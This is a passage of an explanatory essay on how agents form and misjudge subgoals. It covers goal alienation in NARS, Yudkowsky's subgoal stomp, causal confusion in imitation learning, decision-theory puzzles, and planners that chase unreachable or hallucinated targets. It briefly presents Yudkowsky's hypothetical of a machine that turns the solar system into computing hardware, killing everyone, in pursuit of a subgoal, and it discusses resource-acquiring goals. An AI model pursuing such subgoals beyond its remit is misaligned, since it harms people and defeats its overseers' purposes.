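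Merging also averages the frequencies, so a weak second reason can make an event less desirable. Suppose the employee wants the light on to avoid tripping over the mop, and this reason alone gives the event a desire-value of (0.95, 0.80) and an expected desirability of 0.86. Adding the desire that came from the storeroom lowers the expected desirability to 0.82. So, unlike desirability in Yudkowsky's system, a desire-value isn't a total of the good that an event would do.

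### Worth that attaches to whatever is in mind

In NARS, every derived goal starts from a belief, true or not, that it will help. Steven Byrnes, who writes about the safety of AI that would learn like the brain, describes how motives could form without such a belief. He proposes, as a first approximation, that when a reward arrives, the brain credits whatever thought is active at that moment.

Byrnes gives the example of his own phone. At first he took it out to check Twitter, and didn't like the act of taking it out in itself. After enough repetitions, the credit had spread to reaching into his pocket, and he began doing that without knowing why. He thinks the brain has no deep division between what people want for its own sake and what they want as a means, because it processes a thought that feels good the same way in either case.

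The credit can easily go to the wrong thought. Someone who wins a prize may credit either hard work or lucky underwear. One woman felt butterflies on a date and thought she had found love, but later that evening she discovered she was coming down with flu.

Timing also affects which cause the brain links to an outcome. If someone punches a man who is thinking about last night's television, his attention has to move to the pain before his brain links the pain to a cause, or he will come to dread the programme. Some built-in biases help animals make the right link. Rats readily learn to freeze at a sound that comes before a shock and to feel sick at a taste that comes before vomiting, but they don't readily learn to link a taste with a shock or a sound with vomiting. An animal that feels sick also links the sickness to what it tasted a few hours earlier, which is about how long bad food takes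 to act.

What psychologists call blocking can also keep a mistake in place. The brain learns from surprise, so once one thing predicts a reward well, other things that come with it get little credit. Suppose that for some weeks the caretaker always unlocks the storeroom when he switches on the light, and the employee comes to expect to get in whenever the light is on. If she then starts carrying the key as well, getting in doesn't surprise her, so she gives the key no credit, although it would work on mornings when he is away.

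The rat experiments support the claims about timing and bias. The claim that the brain mixes means and ends rests more on introspection, and Byrnes doesn't think an artificial system would have to mix them. He suggests that such a system might keep a record of how it came to like each thing it likes, though he isn't sure this could work.

### Subgoal stomp as a malfunction

Yudkowsky regards it as a fault to prevent when a subgoal replaces a final goal. The wiki article *Subgoal Stomp*, which uses his term for this, gives the example of a person who seeks money to have a better life, works hard for years, and ends up caring only about money.

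Yudkowsky himself used the term more broadly. In his main example, someone asks a machine to solve the Riemann hypothesis, a problem in mathematics, and it turns the whole solar system into computing hardware, killing everyone. If the machine's final goal was to benefit people, it still has that goal, but it didn't look far enough ahead to see that pursuing the subgoal would defeat that goal.

His remedy is the recheck before major actions. To limit the computation this requires, the machine can put a plan together with quick local rules, then check only the finished plan. It should look further ahead when more is at stake. For example, dropping a refrigerator from a third-storey window calls for a wider search for consequences than opening a bottle of Coke.

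Habits need a further safeguard. Yudkowsky imagines a programmer who asks a machine for the time every evening between 6:22 and 6:53. After eight weeks he asks at 7:13, and the machine, in the habit of starting with "six", answers "Six-thirteen PM". Yudkowsky wants the machine to track where its shortcuts came from, so that when it drops a subgoal it can also drop the shortcuts that depended on that subgoal.

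People often asked Yudkowsky whether a machine might find a subgoal such as curiosity more interesting than its final goal and switch to it. He answered that this projects human psychology onto the machine. In his design, successful curiosity can give the rules behind it more computing time, but it cannot change the final goal. A machine that learned as Byrnes describes wouldn't have this protection by default, because the same process would assign value to both means and ends. Yudkowsky's answer therefore depends on how the machine is designed.

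He acknowledges in a footnote that even his own design has a gap. After a machine completes a one-off goal, it may not have finished updating everything that depended on that goal. Some subgoals could still be marked as valid, and the machine might lock on to one and pursue it.

### Whether a system can afford to recheck

Suppose a system has 10,000 derived goals, each five steps away from an original goal. Rechecking all of them after every change of belief means following 50,000 links each time, while rechecking only the goal behind the next major action means following five. Wang's argument from limited resources is convincing against constant rechecking but much weaker against Yudkowsky's proposal.

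The low-effort check needs a stored path or a quick way to find a new one. It also leaves out minor actions, which would probably include reaching for a phone.

Wang's argument from limited knowledge is harder to answer, because a check can only use what the system believes. A system may believe that B is a proper step towards A when achieving B would make A impossible. Wang thinks that a system allowed only subgoals it can prove consistent with its original goals would be like a conventional computer, which does only what its users literally ask. He concludes that banning goal alienation would also rule out intelligence.

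That conclusion is too strong, because a system that can't catch every error can still correct the ones it has the information to catch. Wang's argument shows that rechecking will sometimes fail, which is a reason not to rely on it alone.

Wang (2012) argues that inconsistent goals are both unavoidable and desirable. In his view, an agent cannot adapt without its goal structure changing, and the change is often good. He points out that people enjoy music and games for their own sake, whatever purpose these once served, and that many high achievers love the activity more than what it brings them. Human nature, he writes, grew out of animal nature and departed from it. But these examples seem good by the standards people have now. They don't show that a designer who wants a machine to keep serving its original purpose should give up that aim.

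Wang doesn't conclude that such a machine would be out of control. An alienated goal still comes from an earlier goal and a belief, so he wants designers to attend to the machine's experience as well as its original goals. He would also let potentially dangerous goals form, such as acquiring resources, but prevent them from becoming dominant.

The decision rule in NARS doesn't ensure this, since it gives original goals no priority over derived ones. In the storeroom example, the original goal has an expected desirability of 0.95 and the key has 0.91. Entering the original goal a second time raises its expected desirability only to 0.97, because desirability can't go above 1. A derived goal with enough support can come close to that value or exceed it.

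### Outliving a purpose and never having one

Goal alienation, as Wang describes it, can happen to a subgoal that was once useful and to one that never was. The key to the emptied storeroom was once useful. It still gets the employee into the room, but she no longer has any reason to be there. The workaholic's money is similar, since it once paid for a better life. The corridor light, however, never helped the employee get in, even when she wanted to, and lucky underwear never helped anyone win a prize.

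Rechecking catches the first fault but not the second. If the employee asks herself why she wants the key, she remembers the storeroom, realises that it is empty and stops looking. If she asks why she wants the light on while the storeroom is still in use, she answers that it helps her get in, and because she believes this, she finds no reason to drop the goal.

Failure has the opposite effect. If she switches on the light every morning, she finds the door locked about three times in four. If she adds these mornings to her earlier record of 17 successes in 26, the frequency falls below one half after about 17 more mornings, and under the formulas in NARS the belief then counts against switching on the light. She gets no such warning about the key, because it keeps opening the door, and each success strengthens her belief that it works.

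Neither method helps much with a motive like the one in Byrnes's phone example. A man who reaches into his pocket without knowing why has no stated reason that he could recheck, and because he isn't expecting anything in particular, no result would count as a failure.

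## Whether a regularity shows that the subgoal brings about the goal

An agent that learns from experience records which events occurred together. To choose a subgoal, it also needs to know what will happen if it causes one of those events itself. Yudkowsky's lightning machine handled that question separately, and Drescher's system uses marginal attribution to test actions by taking them, but many learners do neither.

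### A record that leaves out who acted

Suppose a door is open 30 per cent of the time. A lamp beside it is lit 90 per cent of the time when the door is open and 10 per cent of the time when it is shut, because someone indoors usually controls both. In 1,000 observations, the lamp is lit 270 times with the door open and 70 times with it shut. An agent that sees the lamp lit should therefore put the chance of an open door at 270 out of 340, or 79 per cent. If the agent lights the lamp itself, the chance stays at 30 per cent, because lighting the lamp does not affect the door.

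Now suppose the agent has seen someone else light the lamp 100 times and found the door open 79 times. It then lights the lamp itself 100 times and finds the door open 30 times. If it records only that the lamp was lit, it counts 109 open doors in 200 cases and estimates a 55 per cent chance that the door is open. This is too low when someone else has lit the lamp and too high when the agent has. Further attempts of its own would lower the estimate only slowly, and would make it less accurate when someone else lights the lamp. If the agent had also recorded who lit the lamp, it would have had both estimates right, at 79 and 30 per cent, after the first 200 cases.

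The agent can still be misled if it compares the wrong figures. The door is open 30 per cent of the time when the agent lights the lamp and 30 per cent when it keeps the lamp off itself, so lighting the lamp makes no difference. But lighting it looks like a large improvement if the agent compares that 30 per cent with the 4.5 per cent it saw when it only watched and the lamp was off.

An agent can sometimes learn whether a subgoal brings about its goal without a theory of causes. According to *Outcome-Aware Agents* (2026), observing an action and performing it give the same probabilities for what follows if the agent takes account of its own action and the full state of the world, and nothing unobserved influences both the action and the outcome. Under these conditions, a program that only predicts what follows each action will learn the correct effects if it has enough varied data.

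*WhatIf* (2026), a study of robots that handle objects, sets out similar conditions and explains what happens when they aren't met. Suppose the agent lights the lamp only when it hears footsteps indoors, and doesn't record the footsteps. If the door is open on 70 of 100 such occasions, the agent will credit the lamp with a 70 per cent success rate, even if its record marks its own actions. The agent could correct this by recording the footsteps too, or by tossing a coin to decide when to light the lamp. It also has to leave the lamp off sometimes for comparison.

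*Math for AI safety* (2026) describes a theorem by Richens and Everitt about agents that choose nearly as well as possible under every local intervention. For almost all decision problems of a certain class, one can work out from such an agent's choices alone an approximate causal model of whatever affects its success. The model is more accurate when the choices are closer to optimal. So an agent that has learned only that lit lamps go with open doors can do well for years, but it will choose badly under some interventions, such as putting the lamp on a timer.

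### Two sequences at once

Even an agent that does everything itself can misread the results if it does two things at once. In Prentis and Bakkour's (2025) *A semantic bias for accurate predictive learning in multidimensional environments*, 100 people played a game about a robot factory. On each turn, a player saw a target robot with two parts and chose two parts for a "builder" robot, which then produced a finished robot. The player earned a point for each finished part that matched the target.

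Each builder part produced one finished part. When builder parts A1 and B1 appeared together, A1 produced A2 and B1 produced B2, but the player also saw B2 follow A1 and A2 follow B1. Pairing A1 with different parts helps to separate the true links from the false ones. If A1 appears 100 times, half with B1 and half with another part, A2 follows it 100 times and B2 only 50. If A1 always appears with B1, the counts are equal and the player can't tell which part produced which.

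Prentis and Bakkour also simulated learners that predicted, for each feature, which others would follow. When only one sequence ran at a time, the learners eventually earned the same reward whether the sequences had one step or four. When two ran at the same time, they earned less, and their reward fell further as the sequences got longer, although every step produced two true links and two false ones. Learners designed to ignore the false links did about as well as with one sequence.

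False links do more damage in longer sequences because the learner builds long predictions out of short ones. A true link always leads to the same next feature, but false links lead to features of other sequences that happened to be running at the same time, and those features have false links of their own. As a rough illustration, if half the weight at each step goes to other sequences and never returns, only a sixteenth of the weight in a four-step prediction stays on the right sequence. A subgoal several steps from its goal depends on this kind of prediction.

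People may avoid some of these errors by using what they already know about which things belong together. For half the players, builder heads produced heads and builder arms produced arms, while for the others the links crossed categories, so a head might produce an arm. When links stayed within a category, true links influenced choices more strongly relative to false ones, by 0.88 on the statistical model's log-odds scale (95 per cent interval 0.19 to 1.59). Players whose links crossed categories also depended more on familiar targets. Half the targets appeared twice as often as the rest, and the earnings gap between common and rare targets was 0.14 points larger for these players.

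The experiment had no neutral group, so it can't show how much of the difference came from prior knowledge helping one group and how much from it misleading the other. The two groups did about equally well on new combinations of parts. A model that learned about separate features best described 46 players, and random choice best described 24. Among the 46, the model's estimate of how strongly a player suppressed false links didn't differ clearly between the groups. The evidence that prior knowledge helped therefore comes from the players' choices during training.

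More practice might not have removed the false links. Prentis and Bakkour ran the models of those 46 players through larger simulated games, with 1,080 training trials instead of 72. Models that barely suppressed false links did well on familiar combinations of two features but clearly worse on new ones, and they did badly on both when there were four features at a time.

### Agents that take their own choices as evidence

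An agent can also mistake its own choice for information about the world. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) describes how this happens in sequence models, which learn to predict the next item in a series, as a language model predicts the next word. Such a model can imitate an expert by predicting the expert's next action and then taking it.

In the simplest example, one box contains a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize. A program that has seen many of these choices, but not what the expert knew, correctly learns that a prize always follows the expert's choice. When the program itself picks a box at random, it still predicts a prize with certainty, although the chance of a prize is one half. The expert's knowledge is a common cause of the choice and the prize, but the program chooses without that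 knowledge.

The error can persist even when the imitator's actions fail. In another of their examples, an agent faces five levers. The best one pays out 75 per cent of the time and the others 25 per cent. The expert pulls the best lever 60 per cent of the time and each of the others 10 per cent. Suppose the imitator happens to pull lever 3 three times and gets nothing. The table gives its belief that lever 3 is the best, calculated from these figures.

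| | Own choice counts as evidence | Own choice doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Before the first pull | 20% | 20% |
| After choosing lever 3 | 60% | 20% |
| After the first pull fails | 33% | 8% |
| After three failed pulls | 67% | 1% |

Each time the agent chooses lever 3, it multiplies the odds of that lever against any other by six, because an expert would be six times as likely to choose it if it were the best. Each failure divides the odds by only three, so the agent becomes more confident in lever 3 even when it fails. In two of three sample runs of 20 pulls, Ortega and colleagues' imitator got stuck on a poor lever. When it didn't count its own choices as evidence, it settled on the best lever in all three runs.

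*Can In-Context Learning Support Intrinsic Curiosity?* (2026) uses the same condition to define an action as an intervention: taking it must not change the agent's beliefs about hidden facts. Ortega and colleagues proposed to train agents this way by letting the agent act and then showing it what an expert would have done in that position. They saw no general way to do this from recordings alone. This problem does not arise if the agent can observe everything relevant that the expert observed.

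Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, found a remedy that doesn't need an expert on hand. They trained a small model on games in which experts opened a padlock with 15 switches. Ten switches had the same correct setting in every game. The other five varied, and only the experts knew their settings. In these games the lock opened once an expert had set those five, so the model predicted that its own guesses would work too. The researchers then retrained it on its own attempts, with the failures labelled as failures. This removed most of its false confidence but didn't teach it the code. The measure of false confidence, which is zero when there is none, fell from 1.39 to 0.18, while the success rate rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 per cent.

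Records of other people's actions can also make a good subgoal look bad. In a card game described by Douglas and colleagues, a player chooses a diamond or a heart three times. Three diamonds always win, an opening heart wins half the time whatever comes next, and anything else loses. Players who choose at random win only a quarter of the time after opening with a diamond, because most of them later choose a heart. A program that imitates the winners therefore opens with a diamond only a third of the time, although it wins every game it opens that way. If it retrains repeatedly on its own wins, that share rises to a half, then two thirds, then four fifths. Douglas and colleagues proved that such retraining approaches an optimal strategy, provided the original players sometimes tried every move.

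A language model's own earlier output can mislead it in a similar way. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with numbers attached and asked them to keep a running total as the words came up. They then rewrote the models' earlier answers to include a chosen share of errors. The more errors they put in, the more mistakes the models made at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reasoned before answering showed no effect. Sinha and colleagues suggest that a model trained to continue a text predicts more errors after a history full of them. The experiment shows that earlier errors cause later ones, but it doesn't test this explanation directly. Task difficulty also matters. *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026) reports that models could keep a written counter that only went up by one,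 even though they lost track of the running total.

### Braking when the brake light is on

An imitator can also mistake an effect of the expert's action for its cause. *Causal Confusion in Imitation Learning* (de Haan, Jayaraman and Levine, 2019) describes a program that learns to drive from recordings of a human driver. The camera shows the road and a dashboard light that stays on while the driver brakes, so the program can predict most of the braking from the light alone. When the program itself drives, the light comes on only after it brakes, so if it relies on the light, it doesn't start braking. A program that can't see the dashboard has to learn to brake from what is on the road, such as a pedestrian ahead, and it drives well.

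*Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal* (2024) describes this as the difference between seeing and doing. P(brake | light) is close to 1, while P(brake | do(light)), the probability of braking when the light is switched on directly, is just the ordinary chance that the driver brakes. The program isn't pursuing the light as a subgoal, but an agent whose goal was to stop the car could learn that subgoal from the same record. Because the light nearly always comes on before the car stops, the agent might try to stop the car by wiring up the bulb.

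De Haan and colleagues cite an experiment in which programs learned to drive in a realistic video game. A program that received the car's recent path predicted the expert's actions better than one that didn't. But when it drove, it covered about half the distance and had nearly twice as many collisions as the other program. Testing a learner on more recordings of the expert won't reveal this fault, because the recent path predicts the expert's actions in those recordings too.

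One remedy is to train a single program that can work with any of its inputs hidden, then test it with different sets hidden. If it does better without the brake light, it should ignore that input. With 30 inputs there are over a billion possible sets, so the method estimates a separate score for each input instead of testing every set. In a simulated hopping task, it needed tens of attempts, while a rival method needed about 1,500. It works less well when each input mixes several facts, such as whether the brake light is on and whether a pedestrian is present, because hiding one fact then hides part of the other.

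*Causal Imitation Learning under Expert-Observable and Expert-Unobservable Confounding* (2025) treats this confusion, like the one Ortega and colleagues describe, as a case of a hidden common cause. The hazard makes the driver press the pedal, which turns on the light, and it also keeps the driver braking afterwards. In both cases, the imitator treats evidence of its own past action as evidence of something only the expert knew.

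Among later remedies, *GABRIL* (2025) uses a record of where the demonstrator was looking to guide the program towards what mattered. But *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation* (2026) lists many forms of the problem that remain. A driving program that receives its own speed as an input may learn that a stopped car stays stopped, and a robot may link its actions to the camera angle and ignore its instructions. Each case has needed either its own fix, which has not been shown to work on the others, or an expert who can answer questions during training, which is expensive. More recordings may not help either, since copying an input can solve the imitation task exactly.

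### Chocolate and migraines

Philosophers have asked whether someone who knows that a link isn't causal could still have a reason to act on it. Evidential decision theory ranks each action by how good the outcome is expected to be, given that one takes it. Causal decision theory ranks actions only by what they would be expected to bring about.

Huw Price's *Agency and probabilistic causality*, from 1991, uses an example like that of Cheryl and her bananas, except that the common cause is the bodily state before a migraine, which makes people want chocolate. Coco loves chocolate and gets migraines. *Egan and Agents* gives the case numbers. A migraine is worth −100 to him and the chocolate 1. The chance that he is in the pre-migraine state is 90 per cent given that he eats chocolate and 20 per cent given that he doesn't, and the state always leads to a migraine. So on the evidential theory,

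$$\text{eat} = 0.9 \times (-100) + 1 = -89 \qquad \text{abstain} = 0.2 \times (-100) = -20$$

and Coco should abstain. This looks like a mistake because he is either in that state already or he isn't. In both cases he will be better off by 1 if he eats the chocolate. The philosopher David Lewis called the evidential advice a useless policy of "managing the news": Coco would get better news about his head without making a migraine any less likely.

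Defenders of the evidential theory reply that Coco has more evidence than these figures include, because he can feel whether he wants chocolate. The table shows an invented population that matches the 90 and 20 per cent figures. In this population, the pre-migraine state affects what people eat only by giving them an urge.

| | People | In the pre-migraine state |
|---|---|---|
| Feel the urge and eat | 100 | 90 |
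| Feel the urge and abstain | 100 | 90 |
| Feel no urge and abstain | 1,200 | 170 |

Of the 1,300 people who abstain, 260 (20 per cent) are in the pre-migraine state, but most of the 1,300 never wanted chocolate. Once Coco notices his urge, he should compare himself with the 200 people who also felt it. Their risk is 90 per cent whether or not they ate chocolate. Eating is then worth −89 and abstaining −90, so eating is also the better choice under the evidential theory.

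Price's own reply depends on Coco's reasons. If Coco abstains only to avoid a bad sign, that motive explains his choice without reference to his bodily state. So the general figures for people who abstain don't apply to him, and he has no figures for people who abstain for this reason. In *Commentary The Practical arrow*, Price recalls that he and Peter Menzies argued in 1993 that an agent's probabilities can differ from an observer's for this kind of reason, and that causation should be understood in terms of the agent's probabilities. According to the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, one attraction of the evidential theory is that philosophers understand probabilistic independence much better than causal independence.

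The reply about the urge works if Coco can feel it and the bodily state has no other influence on his choice. If the state also weakened his resolve, people who gave in would be at higher risk than people who resisted, even with the same urge, and under the evidential theory he should again abstain. Price's reply has a similar limit. A forum post, *Chocolate Ice Cream After All?*, argues that in a related puzzle the right choice depends on whether the earlier subjects knew about the link. If they knew about it and the pattern still held, an agent can't assume that knowing about it makes him an exception.

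Ignoring what one's own action reveals can also lead to bad choices. *Egan and Agents* discusses a case by Andy Egan in which Paul can press a button that kills all psychopaths. Suppose this would be worth 20 to him if he survived, dying is worth −100, and he thinks there is a 5 per cent chance that he is a psychopath. At that probability, pressing is worth 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 100 = 14. But he is also confident that almost nobody except a psychopath would press the button. If pressing would raise the probability to 90 per cent, it is worth −88. Most people agree with Egan that Paul shouldn't press. He would press if he followed the rule that helped the imitator with the levers, which was never to count one's own choice as evidence. But Paul's choice is evidence about whether he is a psychopath, and therefore about whether the button would kill him.

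### When a link that isn't causal might justify action

In a 2009 talk, *Choice Machines, Causality, and Cooperation*, Gary Drescher argued that it can make sense to act for the sake of something that one's action doesn't cause. Suppose the universe is deterministic, and a person wants the world of a billion years ago to have been in a state that would lead to her raising her hand now. She only has to raise it. She doesn't change the past, but if she had kept her hand down, the past would have been different.

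Drescher applies this to Newcomb's problem. A person may take a closed box alone or with a clear box containing $1,000. A very reliable predictor has already put $1 million in the closed box if it predicted that she would take only that box, and nothing if it predicted she would take both. People who take both boxes point out that the contents are fixed, so the clear box always adds $1,000. Drescher replies that people who take one box can expect to leave with far more money, and they know how the predictor works before they choose. If p is the chance that the prediction is right, then on his reasoning taking one box is worth $1,000,000p and taking both is worth $1,000,000(1 − p) + $1,000. Taking one box is worth more when p is above 50.05 per cent.

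Drescher makes a similar argument about two players who must each cooperate or defect without communicating. They get $99 each if both cooperate and $1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets $100 and the other gets nothing. Defecting pays $1 more whatever the other player does. But if both are certain to reason correctly about the same problem, each can expect the other to reach the same answer, so Drescher thinks they should cooperate. He admits that he relies on intuitions about examples and has no formal theory of what "would be" the case if someone acted differently. He also leaves open how far the argument applies to people who reason imperfectly.

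His argument doesn't help Coco, whose bodily state doesn't depend on how he reasons about chocolate. It doesn't help the agent at the door either, as long as the person indoors pays no attention to what the agent is likely to do. But suppose that person unlocks the door whenever he expects the agent to light the lamp, and is right nine times in ten. The lamp still has no effect on the door, so lighting it is a spurious subgoal by the definition in terms of doing. Yet the agent would find the door open 90 per cent of the times it chose to light the lamp and 10 per cent of the times it chose not to. If the agent tested whether the lamp mattered by letting a coin toss decide when to light it, the person could no longer predict what it would do, and the link would disappear.

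## Whether the subgoal can be reached and still helps in the present situation

Having the right key lets the employee through a locked door, and no common cause explains the link. An agent that knows this can still choose a useless subgoal, because a link that usually holds may fail in the present case, or the agent may be unable to reach the subgoal from where it is.

### A chain that breaks in the middle

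Yudkowsky allows for broken chains, in which C usually leads to B and B usually leads to A, but C never leads to A. Suppose the storeroom door is now always locked, and its new lock checks for a chip inside the key. The employee can order a copy of the key at a hardware shop (C), which usually gets her a key (B), and people with a key can usually open the door (A). The shop cuts a copy for 80 of 100 orders. Staff try keys in the lock 1,000 times, including one try with each of those 80 copies. The door opens 900 times, but never with a copy, because the copies lack the chip.

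If she multiplies the two rates, she expects ordering a copy to get her into the storeroom 0.80 × 0.90 = 72 per cent of the time. The true rate is zero, because the shop copies only the metal and leaves out the chip, so none of its keys work. The shop's keys account for 80 of the 100 failures. If being in the storeroom is worth 100, she would value ordering a copy at 72 before costs, although its true value is zero.

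The full calculation is

$$P(A \mid C) = P(B \mid C)\,P(A \mid B, C) + P(\text{not } B \mid C)\,P(A \mid \text{not } B, C)$$

Multiplying the two rates gives the right answer if P(A | B, C) equals P(A | B), meaning that once she has a key, its source makes no difference. C must also lead to A only through B, so that the second product is zero. Here P(A | B) is 0.9, but P(A | B, C) is 0.

From the two rates alone, she can conclude only that the chain works between 0 and 80 per cent of the time, because all 80 copies could be among the 100 failures. If the door had opened 950 times, at most 50 copies could have failed, so at least 30 must have worked. An overall rate is therefore least informative about an unusual route. When thousands of people get their keys from the security office, a handful of copies can fail every time and hardly affect the rate.

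An agent with Drescher's schemata can correct the error by adding the missing context. Its schema "if holding a key, try the door, then open" has worked in 900 of 1,000 tries, or 90 per cent. When it compares successes with failures, it finds that the key had a chip in all 900 successes but in only 20 of the 100 failures. The more specific schema, "if holding a key with a chip, try the door, then open", has worked in 900 of 920 tries, or 98 per cent. A planner that works backwards from this schema looks for a way to get a key with a chip, and ordering a copy won't provide one.

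The repair works only if the agent can detect the chip, or at least remember where each key came from. The planner must also stop using the old schema, which Drescher's program never deletes. Ramstad's version would have rejected the faulty chain only by luck, because 0.72 is just below its threshold of 0.75. If the shop had filled 85 orders out of 100, the product would have been 0.765, and the program would have accepted a chain that never works.

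### Targets that the agent cannot reach

Some planners aim for states that they can't reach. *Rejecting Hallucinated State Targets during Planning* (Zhao, Sylvain and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that get their targets from a generator, a learned model that proposes future states. A generator can combine parts of past experience in new ways, so some of its targets are impossible to reach.

The main test world is a grid with lava, a sword, a shield and a monster. The agent needs both items to defeat the monster, and it can't drop either after picking it up. The subgoal generator might propose a state with no agent in the grid, which the agent can never reach. It might also propose a state in which the agent holds only the shield. The agent can reach that state if it holds nothing, but not if it has already picked up the sword.

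A planner normally values a target as the reward it expects along the way plus the value of the state where it expects to end up. If it assumes that it will arrive, it counts the value of that state even when it cannot reach it. If each step reduces the value of the final reward by 5 per cent, a real route of 20 steps is worth 0.36 of the reward, while a nonexistent shortcut of 8 steps appears to be worth 0.66, so the planner chooses the shortcut.

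In this world, about 3 per cent of the generator's targets were permanently unreachable and about 5 per cent were temporarily unreachable. Even rates this low can matter, because a planner compares many targets and picks the one that looks best. If it considers ten targets and each has an independent 8 per cent chance of being unreachable, the chance that at least one is unreachable is 57 per cent.

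Zhao and colleagues add an evaluator, a small neural network that estimates how many steps D the agent needs to get from a state s to a target g. After each recorded step to a new state s′, it updates its estimate:

$$D(s, g) \leftarrow 1 + D(s', g)$$

D(s′, g) is 0 if the new state matches the target and infinite if the episode has ended somewhere else. When a target is unreachable, no step brings the estimate back to 0, so it keeps growing, and nobody has to label targets as possible or impossible. In practice, the evaluator learns a probability for each number of steps, so the chance of arriving within five steps is the sum of the first five probabilities. The last of its 16 categories covers 16 or more steps, which makes a distant target hard to tell from an impossible one.

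The evaluator needs training examples with impossible targets as well as reachable ones. A common method supplies only reachable ones, because it takes a recorded step and uses a state the agent reached later in the same episode as the target. Zhao and colleagues therefore draw only half the targets this way and take a quarter from other episodes in the same maze. If the agent took the sword first in one episode and the shield first in another, for example, the evaluator can learn that an agent with the sword cannot reach the state "only the shield". The last quarter comes from the generator itself, so that training includes the kinds of impossible targets the evaluator will have to reject.

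They attached the evaluator to three planners.

| Planner | How it uses targets | What the evaluator changes |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | Links candidate states into a network and picks the best path | Cuts the links to unreachable states |
| LEAP | Searches for a short sequence of subgoals | Makes sequences with an unreachable subgoal look endless |
| Dyna | Imagines the next state and learns from it | Skips imagined states that the agent can't reach in one step |

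Skipper and LEAP trained on 50 mazes and were then tested on new ones, some with more lava and some with less. With the evaluator, both aimed for unreachable targets less often and succeeded more often in the new mazes. The evaluator also made Dyna's value estimates more accurate and improved its performance in its training mazes. Each comparison used 20 runs. The gains also appeared in a second world, where the agent only has to cross the lava and no target is temporarily unreachable. In that world, Skipper benefited most from training on the generator's own targets, while in the world with the monster it benefited most from targets taken from other episodes. This difference would make sense if the evaluator helps by recognising the kind of unreachable target that is common in each world.

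The worlds are small enough for the researchers to calculate exactly which states are reachable. Even so, LEAP failed so often in the monster world that they had to shrink that world's grid from 12 by 12 to 8 by 8 to get results they could interpret. They also adapted the evaluator to Dreamer, a planner for more complex settings, but lacked the computing power to get results.

An evaluator can make the opposite mistake and reject a subgoal that the agent could reach. Its estimates depend on the agent's current skill, so it may rate a useful subgoal as unreachable until the agent has learned to reach it.

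### Pruning goals by whether the agent controls them

An earlier method, from Bagaria and Schaul's *Scaling Goal-based Exploration via Pruning Proto-goals* (2023), removes bad candidates before the agent starts to plan. It begins with a large list of possible goals, such as every word that might appear in a game's messages, and removes those the agent has never observed, can't reach from any state in its memory, or can't control.

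To test whether the agent can control a goal, the program compares a policy that seeks the goal with one that avoids it. If both are about equally likely to reach the goal, the program drops it. In one test, the agent drives a taxi on a five-by-five grid and has 34 candidate goals, one for each place where the taxi, the passenger or the destination could be. The program keeps goals about moving the taxi and later adds goals about moving the passenger, but it always drops goals about the destination because the agent can't change it.

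This pruning applies to the whole environment, not to the agent's current state. In the monster world, it would keep "holding only the shield" even after the agent had picked up the sword, because that state can be reached from elsewhere. Bagaria and Schaul's agent accounts for its current state separately, by sampling several goals that it has rarely achieved and pursuing the one it is most likely to reach from where it is.

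Pruning goals that the agent has never observed takes little computation, but it also excludes new states that would be useful. The program partly compensates by combining goals it achieves more than 60 per cent of the time. If it can reliably get the key and reliably reach the door, it adds "at the door with the key" to its list of goals.

### Language models that split tasks into steps

Language models often begin a task by splitting it into steps. In *LLM-based Agents Suffer from Hallucinations*, Lin, Ning and colleagues (2025) classify such a plan as a hallucination when it contains "irrelevant or infeasible sub-intentions". A model may add an irrelevant step, leave out a necessary one, or put steps in the wrong order.

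Aghzal, Stein and Yao (2026), in *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?*, measured how often this happens on 104 tasks on live websites, such as finding the nearest branch of a shop. A small model, GPT-5 nano, wrote two plans for each task, one in plain language and one in PDDL, a formal planning language. Each step in PDDL must have explicit preconditions and effects, much like the context and result of a schema. The researchers compared both kinds of plan with plans based on experts' annotations.

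| | Human plan | Plain language | PDDL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average number of steps | 3.04 | 5.51 | 4.39 |
| Model's steps that match no human step | | 29.4% | 15.4% |
| Human steps that the model split up | | 29.5% | 22.7% |
| Human steps that the model left out | | 4.2% | 2.2% |

The model added far more steps than it left out, and explicit preconditions roughly halved the share of unmatched steps. An unmatched step can still be useful. One of them was a second search in case the first found nothing. About 70 per cent of the time, splitting a step turned one that the model couldn't carry out into steps that it could.

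Even with a human plan, the model completed only 36.4 per cent of the tasks, so the plans weren't the main obstacle. When the model could revise its plan once after exploring the site, the share of steps in plain-language plans that didn't match the expert's rose to 35 per cent, yet it completed more of its steps and more tasks. A plan written before the model explores the site can match an expert's and still contain steps that don't work there.

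In *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback*, Hounwanou, Eze and Gaba (2026) found that Qwen 2.5, a 14-billion-parameter model from 2024, listed an average of 8.0 subgoals per task on 20 grid-world tasks, when about 3.6 would have been enough. Of the 8.0, 5.3 matched none of the needed subgoals. Many were just too detailed, such as "Turn left to face the wall" on the way to a key. This detail caused a problem when the researchers used the plans to guide a learning agent. The program that checked for completed subgoals looked for phrases such as "pick up" and didn't recognise the model's wording. It never registered a subgoal as done in any of the three runs, so the agent stayed on the first one throughout, just as it would have if it couldn't reach that subgoal.

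A missing step can stop a plan. In an example from *RePlan-Bot* (2026), a household robot plans to pick up a sponge from a closed cabinet without opening the cabinet first. Picking up the sponge is a sound subgoal, but the robot can't achieve it yet. The paper's remedy is to have a language model review the plan before the robot starts and add "open the cabinet".

*LLM-BabyBench* (Malek, Choukrani and colleagues, 2025) separates this kind of omission from a failure to understand the task. A model reads a complete description of a grid world and lists the subgoals for a mission. A reliable program then carries out the list and may add steps that the model left out, but it isn't given the final goal. If the mission succeeds only with this help, the model identified the right aim but left gaps in the plan. A later revision of the benchmark covers newer models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4.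 On long missions, success without help fell to zero, but some missions still succeeded with it. The models could predict the effects of actions, and in a separate test Opus 4.6 got the outcome of a given sequence right 92 per cent of the time.

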